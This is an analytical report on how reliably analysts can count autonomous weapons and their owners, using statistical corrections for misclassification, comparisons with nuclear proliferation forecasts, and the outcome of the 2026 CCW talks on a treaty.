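None of the five reaches the top rung. The Russian drones rank higher than the Ukrainian ones, but this does not show that Russia has automated more of its attacks. Ukraine recovers Russian wreckage and publishes what it finds, while the evidence here about Ukraine's drones comes from its own officials, companies and supporters. Wreckage is also an unrepresentative sample, because drones that explode as intended destroy much of the evidence that duds preserve.

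### Are autonomous weapons "routinely used"?

In the summary of its latest yearbook, SIPRI (2026) lists autonomous weapon systems among five technologies "now being routinely used in armed conflicts", along with precision-strike weapons, AI-assisted targeting, drone swarms and cyber operations. The summary gives no source, number or definition for this statement, which is surprising because SIPRI had been careful with its own inventory.

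Elsewhere in the same yearbook, Bruun and colleagues characterise these weapons by what they "can" do without human intervention, which makes SIPRI's statement much easier to defend. Every war in which a Patriot battery shoots down missiles involves a weapon with that ability, even if the crew approves each launch. On this reading, such weapons probably are in routine use, but they have been for decades, so the word "now" is misleading.

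Most readers will probably take the statement to mean that drones regularly choose whom to attack, but there is little evidence for that claim. The yearbook covers 2025, so the later Zaporizhzhia attack can't support it. Meduza reported in August 2026 that until then armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that operators had already chosen. Fedorov's drone was still being tested.

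If the V2U, the remaining case, selected its own targets on most of those 30 to 50 daily flights, "routinely" would fairly describe the Russian side of the front in spring 2025. But the number of flights comes from one observer, and the claim that the drone can select targets comes from one intelligence service of a country at war with Russia. Neither has published evidence of who or what chose the targets. SIPRI could have kept its wording for automatic air defences and written "reportedly" for the new drones.

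## How far a count can be from the truth

Outsiders often can't tell whether a wrecked drone chose its own target, and a count adds up dozens of such judgements. Some of the mistakes cancel out, but the remaining error may still be large. Researchers can work out the range of true figures compatible with the published one, and that range is often wide enough to change the conclusion.

### Correcting for misclassification

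Doctors have the same problem with imperfect tests for disease. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that dates from 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a researcher searches 60 countries and flags 20 as having autonomous weapons. The observed share is 20 ÷ 60, or one-third, but the researcher wants to find the true share, which is unknown. Sensitivity, or the detection rate, is the share of countries with such weapons that the researcher flags. Specificity is the share of countries without them that the researcher does not flag.

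The formula comes from adding the real cases on the list to the false positives:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction, which is a fraction. Its numerator is the observed share minus the false positive rate, which is the chance of flagging a country that doesn't have the weapons. Its denominator is the chance of flagging a country that does have them, minus the same false positive rate.

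The table applies the formula to the 20 flagged countries, using three invented pairs of error rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases among the 60 | Correctly flagged | False positives | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | About 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | About 23 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | About 38 | 19 | 1 | 19 |

The published list would look the same in every row. If the researcher lists countries on thin evidence, half the list could be wrong and the true total could be about 11. A researcher who requires wreckage or an official admission before listing a country could produce an almost entirely correct list and still miss half the owners. A researcher who can't tell which row applies should report a range of 11 to 38.

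Researchers can rule out some pairs of error rates from the length of the list alone. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the formula gives minus eight countries, because a method with that specificity would have flagged at least 24 of the 60 countries even if none had the weapons. If a method works better than chance and lists 20 of the 60, its specificity must be at least two-thirds and its sensitivity at least one-third.

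Specificity matters most when real cases are rare. If 10 of the UN's 193 members had a weapon, a search with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 would find nine of them and wrongly add about nine countries that didn't have it. Half the list would be wrong, even though the researcher had classified about 95 per cent of the countries correctly.

### Where the error rates come from

Researchers usually measure error rates by checking some cases with a much more accurate method. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4 per cent. The standard error of the corrected estimate, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself.

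About four-fifths of the variance behind that standard error comes from the specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected people. Researchers who count weapons would have the same problem if they checked only the countries they had flagged. To measure specificity, they also need to check how often their method flags countries that have no such weapons.

No open-source count of autonomous weapons has measured error rates for countries. The closest comparison is probably nuclear weapons, where historians now know much of what governments once hid. Nicholas Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* checks 199 assessments that American intelligence wrote between 1957 and 1966 about whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons. The error rates in the table are calculated from its accuracy figures.

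| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when analysts expected a country to seek the bomb | 14 of 32 | 43 of 51 |
| Correct when they expected it not to | 7 of 11 | 92 of 105 |
| Sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Specificity | 0.28 | 0.92 |

The analysts found about the same share of real cases in both periods, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the 1950s they did barely better than chance, so the denominator of the correction was only 0.06, and a tiny error in the specificity would have made the corrected count badly wrong. The true number of positive cases among the 43 early assessments was 18, but the formula gives 5 with a specificity of 0.26 and 24 with 0.30.

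Borrowing error rates from another period would have been worse still. Correcting the early assessments with the rates from the 1960s would have given about 42 positive cases out of 43, even though the same agencies wrote both sets of assessments, about many of the same countries, only a few years apart. An open-source researcher who borrows error rates from a study of a different weapon takes a much bigger risk.

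Even the standard of truth in this example is disputed, because scholars disagree about which countries were pursuing nuclear weapons and when. Replacing one published list of nuclear programmes with another lowers the analysts' overall accuracy from 78 to 75 per cent. Miller also had to leave out 54 assessments because words such as "could" or "might" made them impossible to mark right or wrong.

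Without a check of this kind, researchers have to guess the error rates, and experts tend to be overconfident in their guesses. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true about 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. The officials were therefore especially prone to believe false statements, which would produce false positives in a count.

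The officials gave these answers quickly in a survey, and they presumably take more care over real decisions. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. Still, the survey is a good reason to distrust a narrow range based only on an expert's intuition. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, so anyone who asks experts for error rates should at least train them first.

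### When two coders disagree

An easier check is to have two people classify the same systems independently. Suppose they each read the files on 100 weapons and record whether each weapon can attack without approval. They both answer yes for 10 and no for 80, and they disagree about the other 10. They agree on 90 per cent of all the weapons, but on only half of the 20 for which at least one of them answered yes.

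Much of that agreement would have happened anyway, because both coders answer no most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If one coder answered yes for 16 of 100 weapons and the other for 14, they would agree by chance in 0.16 × 0.14 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.745 of cases. With observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raw answers may be more useful to a reader than kappa. At least one coder said yes to 20 weapons and both said yes to only 10, so the count is between 10 and 20, before accounting for missing weapons.

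Coders should also write down why they disagreed. One may have missed a brochure that the other found, which more searching can fix. Or they may have read the same sentence but disagreed about whether a drone that switches to a new vehicle has "selected" it, in which case the definition needs to cover that situation.

Two coders can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both be wrong if they rely on the same exaggerated brochure.

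### Hidden data and uneven attention

In the East African survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the HIV test. They tended to be younger and better educated than the others, so Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled them. This raised the estimate from 2.4 to 2.5 per cent. The adjustment works if refusal depends on things the researchers recorded, such as age, and not on whether a woman has HIV.

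Filling gaps in the data with the average of similar but more open countries gives too low a figure if governments hide information because they have the weapons. Researchers can instead give the lowest and highest possible counts. If ten of the 40 unflagged countries publish so little that no search could have found a programme, the raw count of 20 becomes a range of 20 to 30, before any correction for other mistakes.

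Detection also varies with press attention and language. Suppose the English-language press covers 30 of the 60 countries closely and mostly ignores the other 30. A researcher who reads only English flags 12 of the well-covered countries and eight of the others. If specificity is 0.95 for both groups, but sensitivity is 0.8 for the well-covered group and 0.4 for the other, the corrected counts are 14 owners in the well-covered group and about 19 in the other. The neglected group has more owners even though the researcher flagged fewer countries in it.

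Researchers can reduce this problem by searching in more languages, but they should still report results separately for each group. An average error rate can hide large differences even within one set of documents. American analysts were right in about 85 per cent of their 13 assessments of Sweden's nuclear intentions, but in only half of their six on Belgium. With so few assessments, chance may explain part of the gap.

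### Estimating what two lists both miss

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show roughly how much is missing from both. Ecologists developed this technique, called capture-recapture, to study animals. They mark some animals, release them and count how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Researchers now also apply it to lists of people killed in wars.

Suppose list A names 40 autonomous weapon systems, list B names 30, and 15 systems are on both. Half of the systems on list B are also on list A. If list B is a fair sample of all the systems that exist, then list A contains about half of them, and the total is about 80:

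total = (systems on A × systems on B) ÷ systems on both = 40 × 30 ÷ 15 = 80

The lists name 55 different systems between them, which leaves about 25 that neither compiler found.

Now suppose that both compilers rely on the same few defence magazines, so that 24 systems appear on both lists. The estimate falls to 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. The lists name 46 different systems, so the researcher would conclude that only four are missing. The true total could still be 80. Using the same sources increases the overlap between the lists, which lowers the estimate even if both lists miss many systems.

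The calculation depends on several assumptions:

1. No systems enter or leave the population between the two searches.
2. Both compilers use the same definition and the same rule for counting versions, and every entry is genuine.
3. The researcher matches entries correctly.
4. Being on one list doesn't make a system more or less likely to be on the other.
5. At least one of the lists has the same chance of including every system.

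Matching is harder when one weapon has several names, as the Shahed and the Geran do. *Adult mortality before and during the first wave of COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of nine communities in Yemen, explains that treating one person as two reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high, while merging two people into one makes it too low. If the researcher failed to recognise five of the 15 shared weapons, the estimate would rise from 80 to 120.

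Independent lists are just as hard to get. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* compares lists of people killed in protests, two of which drew on social media. Its analysis of three lists could allow for some of the resulting dependence between them. But possibly none of the compilers had enough contacts in smaller towns to hear of deaths there, and comparing their lists can't fix that gap.

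Secret weapons are the equivalent of those deaths. Suppose 80 systems could appear in a magazine or brochure, and another 20 will never appear in any public source. Those 20 cannot be on either list, so the figures of 40, 30 and 15 stay the same. The estimate is still 80 when the true number is 100, and it would still be 80 if there were 200 secret systems. At best, the method estimates how many systems can be discovered from open sources.

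Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, put the difficulty more generally. Every such estimate needs an assumption about how the cases on no list relate to the cases on at least one, and the data cannot test it. With two lists, the assumption concerns a single number k, which compares the odds of being on list B for systems that are on list A and systems that are not:

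missing systems = k × (on A only × on B only) ÷ on both

In the original example, 25 systems are only on list A and 15 are only on list B, so the formula gives 25k systems missing from both lists. If the lists are independent, k is 1 and the total is 80. If k is 3, because famous weapons tend to be on both lists, the total is 130. If k is one-half, because the compilers divided the work between them, the total is about 68. All three values of k fit the observed lists exactly.

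Adding more lists improves an estimate only up to a point. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes two common approaches. Researchers can record every feature that affects whether a case gets listed, such as country and size, and assume that the lists are independent among cases with similar features. Or they can collect several lists and allow some dependence between them, but assume that the interaction involving all the lists at once is zero. With more than three lists, it becomes hard to say what that assumption means in practice, let alone whether it is true.

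SIPRI's inventory and Roff's are poorly suited to this method. Both started from SIPRI's ranking of arms companies, which would increase their overlap, but they treat guided munitions differently, which would reduce it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against giving any estimate when no suitable assumption is available, and that is the right advice here.

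### Inferring a hidden capability

Some researchers estimate each country's capability from many indicators instead of counting weapons. A simple index gives one point for each indicator, so a research paper counts as much as a successful test. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, criticise measures of nuclear proficiency for treating every indicator as equally informative and ignoring measurement error. They instead use a statistical model to estimate proficiency from the indicators.

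Their model belongs to a family called item response theory, which is also used to score exams. An examiner can't observe mathematical ability directly, but can infer it from which questions a student answers correctly. Hard questions separate the strongest students from the rest, and badly written ones tell the examiner little about anybody. In a common version, the chance of observing an indicator in a country is:

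chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (c − b)))

Here c is the country's hidden capability, b is the capability at which the indicator has a 50% chance of appearing, a is how sharply that chance rises with capability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The model estimates c for every country, and a and b for every indicator, from which indicators appear in which countries.

In an invented example with two indicators of skill with autonomous weapons, a published paper on drone swarms has a = 1 and b = 0, and a field test of a drone that picks its own targets has a = 2 and b = 2. A country with a capability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of producing the paper and a 12 per cent chance of holding the test. For a country with a capability of 3, the chances are 95 and 88 per cent. Finding the test is therefore strong evidence for a capability of 3 rather than 1, while finding the paper hardly distinguishes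 the two.

The model also produces a margin of error for each country, which a simple index lacks. This is an advantage when two countries have almost identical evidence, because ranking them tenth and eleventh would suggest a meaningful difference between them. Smith and Spaniel revisit existing research to show how other scholars can account for this uncertainty in their own results.

The approach has a serious weakness, though, because the model measures whatever the indicators have in common. *Validating corruption risk measures* (2023), which applies item response theory to warning signs of corruption, explains that indicators are valid only if they are strongly related to what they are supposed to measure. If that has a single dimension, the indicators should all be strongly correlated with one another. Patents, papers and contracts for autonomous systems might well be correlated, but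 perhaps mainly because large, rich countries produce more of all three. The model would then rank countries by size and wealth rather than by their autonomous weapons.

Nuclear researchers can check their scores against known bomb tests and reactors. Smith and Spaniel report that their estimates fit known patterns of nuclear proficiency. Researchers on autonomous weapons have few such cases to check against, and a country that hid every indicator would get a low score.

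Capability also doesn't show what a country has decided to do with it. Jo and Gartzke (2006) separate having a nuclear weapons programme from possessing the weapons in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*. A country may be capable of both but choose not to pursue either. A capability score could therefore help identify countries that could build an autonomous weapon quickly, but it can't be converted into a number of programmes or weapons.

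### Seven questions to ask of any estimate

Readers can judge most published figures without statistics by asking about the unit, definition, sampling frame, sources, error check, date and funding. The table covers these points for SIPRI's figure for systems with autonomous targeting functions and CSET's for AI-related contract awards.

| Question | SIPRI: at least 154 systems | CSET: 2,857 award notices |
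|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | Types of military system | Documents |
| What qualifies? | Performing at least one targeting task, even if a person decides whether to attack | Anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, related hardware or data work, except medical systems |
| Where did the researchers look? | Mainly 12 arms-producing countries, leaving out most guided munitions | Public Chinese military notices that matched a list of keywords |
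| What are the sources? | Company material, press reports, interviews and other open sources | The notices, with no classified documents |
| Who checked for errors? | The researchers sought three sources for each system and graded reliability, but gave no error rate | People settled disagreements between the title test and the language model, and checked some extracted data, but gave no error rate |
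| What is the date? | April 2017 | 2023 and 2024, with notices missing from early 2023 |
| Who paid? | The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland | The acknowledgements name no funder |

SIPRI's figure of 154 is a reasonably good minimum for the number of types of system that perform some targeting task, but only some of these are autonomous weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen's search covered Germany and Sweden, two of the four countries that paid for the study, so the funders could have influenced the count. They included cancelled German weapons and state that the views in the study are their own, so there is no obvious sign of interference.

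CSET's figure is best read as the number of public notices that met a very broad definition. Rereading a random sample of 200 notices would make it much more informative. If 20 of them did not meet the definition, about a tenth of the dataset, or 286 notices, would be false positives, with a plausible range of roughly 170 to 400. McFaul and colleagues would need a separate sample of rejected notices to estimate how many they had missed.

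### Are such wide ranges any use?

An estimate that between 11 and 38 of 60 countries have autonomous weapons is too wide for some purposes. For example, if a treaty were to enter into force once 25 countries with such weapons had joined, the estimate could not establish whether 25 such countries exist.

The range of possible counts is wide because the rates of false positives and missed cases are both unknown. Researchers can nearly eliminate false positives by counting only confirmed cases. The count then becomes a minimum, which holds however many cases they missed. For example, more than 20 countries besides the United States have adopted Phalanx, so at least that many own an autonomous weapon under the American definition, regardless of any secret programmes.

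Confirming cases also makes the upper end of the range easier to work out. With no false positives, the estimated total is the number of confirmed cases divided by the sensitivity, the share of real cases that the search finds. Twenty confirmed owners would imply about 22 in all if the sensitivity is 90 per cent, and 40 if it is 50 per cent.

Some comparisons survive too, as long as the researcher used the same method on both sides. Suppose the same error rates apply to two groups of countries. Subtracting one group's corrected share from the other's removes the false positives from the numerator:

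true difference = observed difference ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For any method that is better than chance, the denominator is positive and no greater than 1. The group with the larger observed share therefore also has the larger true share, and the true gap is at least as large as the observed one. A researcher can tell which group has the larger share without knowing either error rate, provided that each rate is the same for both groups.

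When the rates may differ, researchers can ask how large the difference would have to be to reverse the result. SIPRI found automatic or semi-automatic air defence systems in 89 countries and vehicle protection systems in ten. The two would be equally widespread only if SIPRI had missed at least 79 countries with vehicle protection, which is very unlikely because the equipment is visible on the outside of tanks. The comparison is therefore safe, even though both figures are out of date and probably too low.

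Comparing countries is much riskier, because some are more secretive than others. SIPRI counted four operational loitering munitions that could attack by themselves, all of them Israeli. If it missed four Chinese designs, China would have as many as Israel.

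## Arms control forecasts built on uncertain counts

Forecasters often start from a count of today's weapons, so an error in the count carries over into their predictions. How much the error matters depends on what they are predicting.

| Forecast | Where a count enters |
|---|---|
| How many states will own autonomous weapons | The number of owners now, and how fast it has risen |
| Whether states will agree on a treaty | Hardly at all, if every state has a veto |
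| How much of the problem a treaty will cover | The total number of owners, which is the denominator |
| Whether anyone will notice breaches | The number of weapons to check, and the share of breaches that inspectors find |

### A rise that happened only on paper

Suppose a research group lists 20 countries with autonomous weapons in 2021 and 30 in 2026. A straight-line forecast gives 40 countries in 2031 and 50 in 2036, while a forecast that assumes constant percentage growth gives 45 and then about 68.

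But suppose the group found only half of the real owners in 2021 and three-quarters of them in 2026, with no false positives in either year. The true numbers were then:

2021: 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40

2026: 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

The number of owners did not change. If it stays at 40, the straight-line forecast for 2031 will be right, and the forecaster will probably trust the 2036 forecast more.

Detection could easily improve this much in five years. Wars leave wreckage to examine, journalists report more on the weapons, and language models make it easier to search foreign documents. Detection can also get worse, as it did when the Chinese notices that CSET had used disappeared from the web. If the detection rate falls from 0.75 to 0.5 while the true number rises from 40 to 60, the list stays at 30.

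With no false positives, growth in the list is growth in ownership multiplied by growth in the detection rate. In the example, 1.5 = 1 × 1.5. The two lists alone can't show which factor is responsible, but researchers can find out by repeating the 2021 search on the 2026 material, with the same languages, keywords and kinds of source. They can also establish when each of the ten new countries got its weapons. If all ten had them before 2021, the rise came from better searching. But researchers are least likely to have discovered the newest purchases, so this method will tend to make recent growth look too slow.

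### What ten members would cover

Suppose ten countries that own autonomous weapons join a treaty. The previous section's invented list of 20 countries was compatible with a true total of 11 to 38, depending on the error rates.

| True number of owners | Share covered by ten members |
|---|---|
| 11 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 38 | 26% |

Ten signatures could mean that almost every owner has accepted the rules or that nearly three-quarters have not, depending on how many owners there are. Members sign in public, so diplomats would know the number of signatories exactly, which makes the share of owners that have signed look more reliable than it is.

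A treaty could include most of the countries that own autonomous weapons and still cover few of the weapons. If ten members own 50 weapons each and one non-member owns 5,000, the treaty covers 91 per cent of the owners but 9 per cent of the weapons. Forecasters should therefore state whether "coverage" refers to countries, weapons or attacks.

Treaty drafters can avoid having to estimate a hidden total by naming the states that must ratify. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 enters into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block it, and the treaty is still not in force.

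### Kennedy's 15 or 20 nuclear powers

In the best-known forecast of this kind, President John F. Kennedy warned at a March 1963 news conference that the world's four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

| Year | Kennedy's warning | States that had tested a nuclear device | Including Israel, which probably had untested weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6 | 7 |

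Even today only nine states have nuclear weapons. India's entry in the table is open to a small dispute over definitions, because India called its 1974 test peaceful and did not have usable weapons until later.

Kennedy's starting count was correct. Nuclear tests shake the ground and spread fallout, so outsiders could be fairly sure that four states had carried them out. The forecast went wrong in inferring what countries would choose to build from what they could build. Anyone forecasting the spread of autonomous weapons has the same problem and must also start from an uncertain count.

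Kennedy was less clearly mistaken, because he qualified his warning with "unless we are successful". States agreed on a partial test ban later in 1963 and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. If those agreements held down the number of nuclear-armed states, the forecast helped to prevent what it described. We can't know what would have happened without the treaties, so we can't tell how much of the error was due to alarmism and how much to the treaties' success.

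Scholars who have studied such predictions mostly blame the forecasters. Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) reviews decades of forecasts and finds that most experts consistently overestimated how fast nuclear weapons would spread, partly because they underrated the reasons to abstain. William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova, in *Divining Nuclear Intentions* (2008), complain that projections seldom rested on theory or empirical research. They discuss two explanations for the restraint, both based on factors that would not appear in a count of reactors or engineers. Jacques Hymans traces decisions to build a bomb to how individual leaders see their nation, and Etel Solingen argues that governments that depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose by building one.

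Forecasters can learn, though. According to Nicholas Miller's figures, American intelligence analysts raised far fewer false alarms in the 1960s than in the late 1950s. The analysts were judging one country's intentions at a time rather than predicting a total.

Autonomous weapons differ from nuclear weapons in how they can be supplied. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb possible, and tracks such material through its members' plants. Target-recognition software has no equivalent material to track. A programmer can copy it in minutes without removing the original, and it runs on cheap modules. Engineers still have to fit the software to a particular drone and test it, but that is far easier than enriching uranium. Countries also export loitering munitions, whereas no state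 is known to have sold a finished nuclear weapon.

So the slow spread of nuclear weapons is no reason to expect autonomous weapons to spread slowly. The distinction between what states can do and what they choose to do applies better to autonomous weapons. The manufacturer of the Super aEgis II sentry gun, for example, says all its buyers chose to keep an operator involved. A forecaster who counted every army with suitable software as an army that lets it choose targets would repeat the 1963 error of treating ability as choice.

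### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's expert group finished its set of elements for a possible agreement in September. The group's mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The Dutch foreign minister, whose country had chaired the talks, called the result "an important step" in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch thought the text understated the progress made but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

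The treaty's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was to decide whether to start them. Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says that states never formally adopted an agenda and spent the whole week in informal session.

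The wording of the decision weakened as the week went on. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives this sequence:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline.
2. On Friday afternoon, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was.
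3. During the night, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two in the morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold blames Russia and the United States for diluting the text, but attributes the objections in the final hours to Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for international rules on these weapons, so its account is not neutral. The Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, describes the same outcome. It quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement"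 but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty.

Nakamitsu's view has some merit. The word "elaborate" was already in the expert group's 2021 mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2022), which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 states moved on to the elements of an instrument, and the work for 2027 and 2028 is the instrument itself. On paper, each mandate has come a little closer to a treaty. But states still haven't agreed that the result should be binding, and any one of them can block it.

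In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres urged states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots (2023) reported. The Associated Press now describes 2026 as his deadline for launching negotiations, which would have been much easier to meet. With less than a month of 2026 left, the Review Conference has neither concluded an instrument nor launched negotiations, so the target has failed under both descriptions.

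### 164 votes and one veto

Support looks much stronger in the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus. On 1 December 2025, 164 states voted for its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), six voted against and seven abstained. The resolution urged CCW members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

The 2026 figure in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* is easy to misread because each resolution is voted on twice, first in the General Assembly's disarmament committee and then in the full Assembly. The committee vote was 161 in favour in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The 163 is probably a committee vote too, since the campaign's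 two earlier headlines gave committee votes. If so, support rose by seven from 2025, but comparing the 163 with the full Assembly's 164 would show a fall of one.

Knowing which states withheld support is more informative than the vote totals. Bruun and colleagues report that Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution in December 2025, and that Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. Those 13 states include the makers of the Harpy, Phalanx, Patriot, V2U, Kargu-2 and the Chinese copy of the Harpy. A resolution can therefore win the votes of 85 per cent of UN members without the support of most of the countries whose weapons regularly come up in discussions of autonomous weapons.

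Votes can also change quickly. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution and against the 2025 one, and Israel went from abstaining to opposing. Bruun and colleagues suggest that the new American administration was one reason. Forecasters who assumed that countries would keep their 2024 positions would have expected too much of the Review Conference.

Under the CCW's consensus rule, counting supporters is close to useless. If each of the treaty's 128 parties had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accepted would be:

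0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

States don't really decide independently, and most of the 128 states were never in doubt. A better forecast would start with the few likely objectors and estimate what each would accept, which doesn't require knowing how many countries own autonomous weapons.

States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. They went outside the UN for the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and for the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which came out of talks known as the Oslo Process. Rauf told Deen that a similar process for autonomous weapons would depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the states that want a treaty are willing to move the talks. In 2025 most of those states still preferred to keep them in the CCW.

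A treaty negotiated outside a consensus forum is more likely to exist, because objectors can't block it, but it will probably cover fewer owners. Suppose the consensus route has a 5 per cent chance of producing a treaty that covers 90 per cent of owners, and the outside route has a 50 per cent chance of producing one that covers 30 per cent. Expected coverage is then 4.5 per cent for the consensus route and 15 per cent for the outside route. The outside route looks better in this invented example, but its advantage would be smaller if the missing 70 per cent included every large producer. Forecasting whether there will be a treaty is therefore not enough without also forecasting who would join it.

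### When would a forecast count as correct?

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, people give probabilities for events, and someone later uses written resolution rules to decide whether each event happened. The decision of November 2026 shows how much those rules matter. An invented example is the question "Will states begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026?"

| Resolution rule | Answer after the Review Conference |
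|---|---|
| CCW members adopt a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol | No |
| CCW members agree to work on the text of an instrument | Yes |
| Major news organisations report that treaty talks have begun | Arguable |

The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 20 per cent chance scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 under the rule about a binding protocol and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 under the rule about an instrument. The same forecast therefore scores well or badly depending on a distinction that diplomats argued over at length.

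Questions about the number of owners are harder to write. The resolution rule has to specify a definition and its date, and name a source that will still be publishing counts when the question closes. SIPRI's inventory would have been an obvious choice in 2017, but a question that relied on its next edition would still be unresolved. A vaguer rule is no safer, because a question about routine use could resolve as yes based on SIPRI's statement that armed forces now "routinely" use autonomous weapon systems, even though the evidence about new drones is thin.

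The better forecasting questions are about events that leave a public record. Examples are whether Russia will accept the word "negotiate" at a CCW meeting by the end of 2028, whether a group of states will open treaty talks outside the CCW, or whether a UN panel will publish a weapon's log showing that software picked the target. These questions are narrower than what most people want to know, but two honest judges would nearly always agree on the answers.

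### Two arguments from rapid spread

Campaigners and sceptics both appeal to the spread of autonomous weapons, and draw opposite conclusions from it. The case for a treaty soon goes roughly like this:

1. Autonomous weapons are spreading quickly to new owners. (This needs counts from at least two dates, made in the same way.)
2. Once many states own a weapon, rules on it become much harder to agree. (This is a claim about politics, but a count is needed to say when "many" has arrived.)
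3. Without rules, the weapons will do serious harm. (This doesn't depend on the number of owners, since one could do great harm.)
4. A treaty agreed soon would prevent a good part of that harm. (This depends on which owners join.)
5. States should therefore agree on a treaty soon.

The case that a ban is already unworkable begins in the same place:

1. Autonomous weapons are spreading quickly to new owners. (This needs the same counts.)
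2. States won't give up weapons that they find useful. (This depends on motives, which no count shows.)
3. A ban that the main owners reject would fail. (A forecaster must know who the main owners are, but not the total.)
4. Nobody could check whether the owners obeyed. (This is a technical question.)
5. A ban is therefore unworkable.

The evidence for rapid spread is weaker than either side tends to assume. Deen introduces the subject by citing the growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", and then reports drone strikes on homes, hospitals and aid workers in Ukraine and Sudan, but gives no sign that those drones chose their own targets. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but haven't been widely deployed.

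Both arguments open with the premise that autonomous weapons are spreading rapidly, which makes both cases sound more urgent than their other premises do. If the number of owners turned out to be a constant 40, that premise would be false, but much of each argument would still hold. Campaigners could still say that the weapons are dangerous, though they would have less reason to hurry, and sceptics could still say that the owners will keep what they have.

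Campaigners and sceptics disagree mainly about timing. Campaigners think widespread ownership will prevent agreement, and sceptics think it already has, but neither side says how many owners that would take. The history of landmines suggests that no such number exists. More than 160 states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, even though most armed forces held them that year. Sceptics can fairly reply that the United States, Russia and China have not joined.

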